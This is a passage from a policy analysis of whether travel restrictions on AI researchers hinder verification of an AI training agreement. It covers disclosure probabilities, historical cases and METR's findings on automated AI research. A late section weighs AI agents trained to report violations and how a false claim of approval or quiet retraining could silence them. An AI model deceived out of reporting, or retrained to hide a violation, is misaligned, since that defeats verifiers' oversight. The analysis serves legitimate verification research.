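|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 | 86.6% | 39.5% |
| 40 key people | 1.64 | 80.8% | 33.8% |
| All 200 | 0.2 | 18.1% | 4.9% |

Restricting the 40 key people lowers the yearly chance by only about 6 percentage points, because the other 160 know about the violation too (see the second column). Without any restriction, the 40 would account for 0.4 of the two expected disclosures, so silencing them completely would still leave 1.6.

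This result depends little on the 1 per cent assumption. If each person started at 0.1 per cent and the list cut that tenfold for the 40 people on it, the yearly chance would fall from 18.1 to 15.1 per cent. A selective list removes little evidence as long as many people outside it know the same thing. It would remove far more if nobody else worked on the project.

The last column covers a shorter period because a forbidden training run might be over in a few months. Its figures were calculated as if disclosures were equally likely throughout the year. On that assumption, a three-month run would probably end before anyone disclosed it, even if nobody were restricted. A later disclosure could still prove that the state had cheated, but it would come too late for other states to stop the run.

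### What the formula leaves out

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because one order can frighten everyone in a laboratory at once, whether or not their names are on a list. If each of 200 people has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing, the chance of at least one disclosure is 86.6 per cent. If a general threat from the government cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18.1 per cent. When the government is equally likely to issue the threat or not, the chance of a disclosure is the average of the two, or about 52 per cent. A verifier who instead gave each person their average chance of 0.55 per cent, and assumed independence, would get about 67 per cent. That estimate is too high because it assumes that some people will still be willing to speak up when others are afraid, whereas the threat frightens everyone together.

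Restricting only a short list of people causes the same problem. If officials stop one well-known researcher at the airport, colleagues who have never applied for permission may also decide to keep quiet. China tells individual founders and executives about the rules privately, which could spread this fear well beyond them, since nobody outside government can be sure who will be next.

Restrictions can also make people angry enough to talk. Qian had lived in the United States for fifteen years before the government turned on him, and Linda Hall Library says he left with no love for the country that had humiliated him. One scientist's story is weak evidence about AI staff, but a little resentment could matter. In the example with 40 restricted people, raising each of the other 160 people's chance of talking from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent would cancel the list's effect. If the government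 restricted all 200, each would have to become ten times as willing to talk to make up the difference, which is hard to believe when their families can't leave either.

The formula also assumes that all insiders are equally informative. In a well-compartmentalised project, 200 people might know about parts of the work while only five know that the parts add up to more than the agreed limit. Without restrictions, the chance of a disclosure from those five in a given year would be about 4.9 per cent, falling to 0.5 per cent if the government restricted them all. The others might still report something odd, such as an unexplained shipment of chips, but the verifier would have to work out what it meant.

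Whether a list of key people includes those five depends on why officials drew it up. A government worried about technology leaks would list the researchers who know how to train a better model. A treaty violation might be more obvious to a finance director who pays for chips at an undeclared site, or to the technician who maintains its power supply. The current Chinese restrictions cover some executives as well as researchers, so they probably include a few people who know about the whole operation. But the restrictions were not designed to hide a forbidden training run, and an official trying to hide one would restrict different people.

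The formula gives the chance that someone discloses a violation, which is higher than the chance that anyone detects it. UN inspectors did not believe Hussein Kamel, who was mostly right, and Colin Powell repeated a story that Rafid al-Janabi had invented. If a verifier dismissed half of all truthful reports for lack of supporting evidence, the chance of at least one useful report from 200 unrestricted insiders would drop from 86.6 to about 63 per cent. Travel limits could lower that chance further by making it harder for a second witness to confirm the first one's account.

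### Interviews at home without a safe exit

Travel limits do not stop interviews inside the country. An engineer on China's exit-approval list could still answer an inspector's questions in Hangzhou if the agreement allowed it. This could suggest that exit controls matter only to verifiers who insist on interviewing people abroad.

An engineer who is free to leave the country can take a risk in an interview with inspectors, then fly out if a manager starts asking questions. Even if they never use that option, it affects what they dare to say. If an engineer can't leave, officials can wait until the inspectors have gone and the news coverage has died down, and then punish the engineer.

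Edward Snowden's conduct in 2013 suggests how much insiders value being able to leave the country. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, flew to Hong Kong before he met journalists and went public about the agency's surveillance. American prosecutors charged him within weeks. He has lived in Russia ever since, which is not a comfortable outcome. Others have leaked secrets without leaving first, but an agreement that relied on insiders to do this would depend on unusual courage.

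Not every interviewee needs a way to leave the country. Engineers who only have to confirm that a declared run is within the limit take little risk by saying so, and the nuclear interviews in Iraq were useful even when the authorities could hear the recordings. Interviews inside the country can therefore help to check a state's declarations. They are much less reliable for finding a violation that the state has ordered its staff to hide, because honest answers are most dangerous then.

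### Whether a new restriction is a warning sign

If a state suddenly stopped its AI researchers from travelling, a verifier would wonder what they knew. The verifier's suspicion should depend on how much more often cheating states impose such rules than honest ones do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of cheating states and 60 per cent of honest ones would tighten their controls in a given year. A verifier who had put the chance of a violation at 10 per cent would raise it only to about 13 per cent after learning of the new rule.

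A large share of honest states probably tighten controls. China, Taiwan and the United States all did so when no agreement limited anyone's AI training, so none of them could have been hiding a breach of one. DIGITIMES's *From free flow to tight control* (2026) describes all three as treating technical talent as a matter of national security. In August 2026, Taiwanese investigators were looking into 17 companies accused of illegally recruiting technology workers in Taiwan.

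The official reasons were also ordinary. Taipei Times' *‘Core tech’ travel limits to start soon* traces Taiwan's rule to frequent reports of Chinese-funded firms posing as Hong Kong or other foreign companies to poach staff or steal technology. Asia Times (2026) says China's new exit rules are meant to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how. Taiwan and China thus adopted comparable controls partly because they feared losing people and secrets to a rival. The rules would look much the same if either government were hiding a forbidden project.

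Governments can also overestimate a threat. Aftergood (2008) found that a 1998 briefing by the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Qian of taking technology from the Titan missile programme to China. The first Titan development contract dates from October 1955, the month after Qian left the United States. If intelligence officials could make that mistake four decades later, a nervous ministry could easily restrict an engineer who knows nothing important.

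A verifier may learn more from the details of a restriction than from its existence. Fear of espionage explains why a government would restrict the best researchers at a famous company. It is a weaker explanation for suddenly restricting electricians and purchasing staff at one data centre, especially a week after inspectors asked about the building. The restriction would be even more suspicious if it let those staff attend trade fairs but not visit the verifier.

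A verifier can only notice such details if it can see who is restricted. Taiwan publishes its list of technologies, so outsiders can at least ask why a new item has appeared. For China's exit-approval list, they depend on leaks to journalists. Huang reports that Beijing already planned to add more people over time, so a verifier could learn little from a few new names. It could learn even less from an absence of news, because a state that already has such controls does not need to add any.

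Baker and colleagues suggest making refusals more meaningful by defining a failure to cooperate as a procedural violation in its own right. Under such an agreement, states could keep their travel rules but would have to tell the verifier about new ones that affect people on its interview list, and let those people attend their interviews. The verifier could then ignore most travel restrictions and investigate cases where a government refused to make an exception.

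## Whether automated research makes restrictions cheaper

The burden on a country of restricting its AI researchers should depend on how many there are. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers did before, could reduce that number. Silencing everyone who knows about a forbidden project might then burden a country less than restricting only some of them would now. This argument is easy to quantify, but some of its assumptions don't match what AI companies were doing in late 2026.

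### What a country pays

Employers may have to pay restricted staff more, because a job that rules out foreign conferences and holidays is less attractive. In May 2026, as China's exit controls began, Bloomberg warned that they could make it harder for the country's AI firms to recruit and keep people. There is little evidence yet on whether this has happened. Chinese companies still sent recruiters to the machine learning conference in Seoul that July, so they were evidently still trying to hire internationally, but this doesn't show how many candidates turned them down.

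Exit controls can also hold down pay. An engineer who can't leave China can't use an offer from California to ask for a raise, so the engineer bears part of the cost. Engineers still abroad can avoid the controls by staying there. If a doctoral student in Toronto decides not to go home, China loses a career's worth of work, and no company records the loss in its accounts.

Missed ideas are the hardest harm to measure. Researchers who rarely meet foreign colleagues may learn of a useful method late, or work for months on an approach that others have already abandoned. The best evidence of this comes from earlier breaks in scientific contact.

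### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War cut off scientists in the Allied countries from colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the split with a boycott. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used this break to measure how much researchers depend on the best foreign work. It combined lists of the world's university scientists with the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

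Scientists largely stopped citing new work from the other side. Its share of citations fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Citations of the other side's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists left out the newer papers because they didn't know about them, rather than for political reasons.

Iaria and colleagues then compared fields within the same country. American biochemists had relied on leading research from the other side, while biologists had relied on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. The researchers found no sign in more than 6,500 obituaries that the affected scientists had died at an unusual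 rate, so war deaths do not explain the result.

The 30 per cent figure is probably too high for AI researchers who only lose the right to travel. Biochemists in 1915 lost the journals as well as the conferences, while an engineer in Hangzhou who can't travel can still read a public paper the day it appears. But AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, and those methods spread when people talk or change jobs. Iaria and colleagues also point out that the main difficulty today is finding the important work among millions of papers, which a well-informed colleague abroad can help with.

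### Investigations that frightened other scientists

A more recent case involved no travel ban. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, investigated whether scientists it supported had undisclosed ties to China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, looked for the effect on American scientists with Chinese collaborators. They compared these scientists with others who had collaborators in other foreign countries, using the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021.

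Jia and colleagues found that the productivity of scientists with earlier Chinese collaborations declined relative to the comparison group, especially when measured by citations as well as papers. The decline was clearest in fields with more NIH funding and more joint work with China. According to SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, both countries also published less than the rest of the world in the affected fields during 2019 and 2020. Scientists told the researchers that they had become reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese partners and had lost research talent and access to laboratories as a result.

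Fortune (2024) described another working paper that followed science trainees moving between the two countries and likewise concluded that political tension was harming cooperation.

NIH can have investigated only a small share of the scientists with Chinese collaborators, so much of the harm probably fell on people it never contacted. China's exit-approval list could also harm people who aren't on it. A promising student might decide against a career in AI because the government could one day add them to the list, so the number of names on it may be a poor measure of the harm it does.

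### The argument in money

The simplest version of the argument leaves out such indirect costs. The total is then the number of people restricted times the cost per person. If automation cuts the number from 200 to 40, the total falls unless the cost per person rises at least fivefold. Suppose that restricting each of the 200 costs $1.5 million a year in extra pay, lost recruits and missed ideas, or $300 million altogether. If the cost rises to $2.5 million each for the remaining 40, the total falls to $100 million. The government would save nothing if the cost reached $7.5 million each.

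These figures are invented, but real staff costs give some idea of their scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts this at more than $100,000 per person per month. A restriction that cost $1.5 million a year would therefore roughly double what a leading American company spends on an average employee. Chinese companies probably pay less, so the example more likely overstates the cost there than understates it.

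The disclosure formula from the previous section gives the effect on a verifier. As before, each insider has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing a violation in a year, or 0.1 per cent under a restriction.

| | 200 insiders | 40 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of restricting each person | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Yearly cost of restricting everyone | $300 million | $100 million |
| Chance of at least one disclosure in a year, without restrictions | 86.6% | 33.1% |
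| The same chance if the government restricts everyone | 18.1% | 3.9% |

Most of the lost evidence comes from having fewer insiders. Cutting their number to 40 lowers the chance of a disclosure by more than 50 percentage points before the government restricts anyone. Restricting those 40 lowers it by another 29 points, at about $3.4 million per point. With 200 insiders, each point costs about $4.4 million, so the smaller group makes restrictions only slightly better value for money.

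The larger change is that a short list of restricted people becomes more effective. A list of 40 people among 200 insiders barely affected the chance of a disclosure, because the other 160 knew the same thing. If only 40 people know about a project, a list of 40 can cover all of them.

Cost alone would rarely decide whether a government imposed such controls. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. At that rate, restricting all 200 people would cost less than 2 per cent of what a leading company spends on computing. A government willing to break an agreement to get a powerful model could already afford that.

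### How much of the research AI does

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

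*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

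Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated what this means for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must do so about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes labour (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*K*), and in a simple model where the two matter equally,

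speed of finding methods ∝ √(*L* × *K*)

With *K* unchanged, a speed-up of two to three times needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

If the tenfold estimate is right, a hidden team of 20 with the same computing power and equally good AI could do roughly the work that once took 200 people. This is the most worrying estimate for a verifier, but it comes from a simple model and could easily be off by a factor of two.

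Such a team could not yet consist of AI alone. METR found that AI was not making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research. In METR's original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the gains were continuing on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

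Models did worse where success depended on judgement. In one test they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement. A secret project would therefore still need a few excellent researchers, who are also the people a government is most likely to put on a list.

That may not last long. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's data that AI research could be close to full automation by the end of 2027. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation sooner than before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later. Such a shortage would help a verifier, because a forbidden project would need more chips, and large clusters are easier to detect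 than small teams.

If Todd's projection is right, automation could make insiders scarce while most technical verification methods are still unfinished and states have to rely on people to verify an agreement.

### Laboratories are still hiring

So far the leading companies have used AI to do more research, not to employ fewer people. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Those totals include sales, legal and other staff, so they don't show how many are researchers, but Cotra describes the human research workforce as growing at roughly its old rate.

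*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why hiring continues. By August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A company in that position has a reason to hire more people who can direct agents and check their work.

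However, the mix of staff is changing. Junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgement. If this continues, a verifier may find fewer junior engineers, and more of the insiders will be senior people with a large stake in the company's success.

Rapid hiring also makes staff lists go out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) quotes an investor's estimate that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months. If that is right, a verifier's year-old list would omit more than half of the current staff.

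All this is evidence against the idea that a whole company will soon shrink to 40 people whom a government can easily control. It is much weaker evidence about the size of a secret project, because a company can employ 5,000 people while a dozen of them run a project the others don't know about. Automation makes that easier, because the dozen can give AI agents work that they would once have needed colleagues to do.

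### Why each remaining person might cost more

If 40 people with AI produce what 200 did before, each produces five times as much. The cost of restricting each person might also rise fivefold, since the company would lose five times as much if that person resigned or missed an important idea. Automation would then save the government no money, because the total would stay at $300 million.

The few researchers who remain would also know that they are hard to replace. A company with 200 researchers can let an unhappy one leave, but at a company with 40, losing two or three could stop a project. Exit controls would keep them from moving abroad, but not from joining a domestic rival or working less hard. The government might have to offer them more money or let them travel.

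The experience of 1914 also suggests that restricting only the best researchers reduces the loss of output by less than their small number implies. Iaria and colleagues found that the output of above-median scientists fell 5 to 15 times more, in absolute terms, than that of below-median ones. Suppose that isolation reduces the output of each of the top 40 researchers in a group of 200 by ten units, and that of each of the other 160 by one unit. Restricting everyone then reduces output by 560 units (40 × 10 + 160), and restricting only the top 40 reduces it by 400. Exempting 80 per cent of the researchers therefore avoids only 29 per cent of the loss.

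AI could also reduce these drawbacks. Agents can read thousands of foreign papers and test the promising methods, which would replace some of what researchers now learn by travelling. And if models acquire the judgement they still lack, each human becomes easier to replace and loses bargaining power. Restricting each person therefore probably has the greatest drawbacks while AI does most of the work but still depends on a few people for the rest, which is roughly where Anthropic was in late 2026. The argument that automation reduces the drawbacks of restrictions fits a nearly automated laboratory better than today's.

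### People and records outside the research team

Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI systems can do all the engineering, an organisation would still have leaders, staff who build and maintain its data centres, and perhaps people who oversee how others use the models. Some of these people could notice a violation without understanding the research.

Construction workers, technicians and suppliers' employees could make a large difference. Suppose 100 of them also know something about the forbidden project, and the government has restricted only the 40 researchers. Because these workers understand less of what they see, assume each has a 0.5 per cent chance of disclosing the violation in a year, half that of an unrestricted researcher. The chance of at least one disclosure that year then rises from 3.9 to about 42 per cent.

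A government could restrict those 100 people too, but it would have to find them first, and many would work for other companies. Restricting them would also cancel most of the saving from automation. The objection is strongest when the state builds a hidden data centre. If the forbidden run takes place in a declared data centre, the builders left long ago and the technicians may see nothing unusual.

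Automated research also leaves more records than conversations between colleagues do, because people give agents written instructions and agents produce code and reports that a company can store. METR interviewed only about 15 of Anthropic's thousands of employees, but it could compare their answers with internal data. An inspector with similar access might need to interview fewer people.

However, Anthropic hosted METR willingly and still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. A rival state's inspectors would probably see less than METR did in private. The inspected state would also control the records and could keep those of a secret project on separate machines.

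Outsiders may also find it hard to judge how small a capable team could be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, contrary to the company's assessment. If a company can misjudge its own progress, a verifier abroad could easily assume that a project needs 200 people when 40 would be enough.

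### Models that report violations

Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems could replace some of the missing human witnesses. States could require developers to train every automated AI engineer to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. Developers could remove this behaviour or never add it, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

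Training AI agents to report violations would help less than it first appears to. A handful of trusted specialists might be enough to retrain a model not to report, so retraining would add few human witnesses. The verifier would also need a technical way to check that the inspected state uses only models with the required training. And an agent in a sealed data centre could not send a report unless someone had built a channel for it, and companies would resist building one because a thief could use it to steal weights or code.

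The verifier also cannot count copies of a model as separate witnesses, because they have the same weights and will tend to respond in the same way. If a false explanation, such as a claim that the verifier has approved the run, stops one copy from reporting the run, it will probably stop the others too. A thousand copies are therefore closer to a single witness, which could be very reliable or completely useless.

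The proposal could still be worth adopting as one safeguard among several. A cheater would have to defeat the reporting behaviour as well as silence the staff, and a failed attempt might leave evidence. But the proposal depends on the same unfinished technical verification that human witnesses are supposed to make up for.

### Restricting people or restricting models

By May 2026, China had begun requiring private-sector AI staff to get approval before leaving the country. Companies still needed large human teams then, so China did not wait for automation to reduce the drawbacks of restrictions. According to Bloomberg, the controls show that Beijing now sees elite AI engineers as strategic assets. A government with that view restricts researchers because they are scarce and valuable, and it accepts the drawbacks.

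Automation could therefore weaken the motive for restrictions while also reducing the harm they do. Once much of a laboratory's research ability lies in its models, a researcher who leaves takes less of that ability with them. If AI makes someone ten times as productive, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, that person would get only about a tenth as much done at a foreign laboratory without comparable AI. A government worried about competitors would then gain more from guarding model weights than from restricting researchers' travel.

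Both governments have already moved toward restricting access to models. The June 2026 order to Anthropic barred foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models, and China's draft export list covers some large models. These controls leave citizens free to attend conferences, so they avoid some of the losses that Iaria and Jia measured.

A shift from travel controls to model controls would mostly help verifiers. Researchers could meet inspectors abroad again, although fewer foreigners would know what the most advanced models can do. But a government that wanted to hide a forbidden training run would still have a reason to control its insiders' travel and speech, because restricting access to a model does not stop people who already know about the run from disclosing it.

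Travel controls would then become a better warning sign. In the earlier example, a new travel rule raised the verifier's estimated probability of a violation from 10 to only about 13 per cent, because 60 per cent of honest states also tightened their travel controls. If honest states guarded their models instead, and only 20 per cent tightened travel controls, the same rule would raise the estimate to about 31 per cent. In late 2026, however, China was still adding controls on both travel and models.
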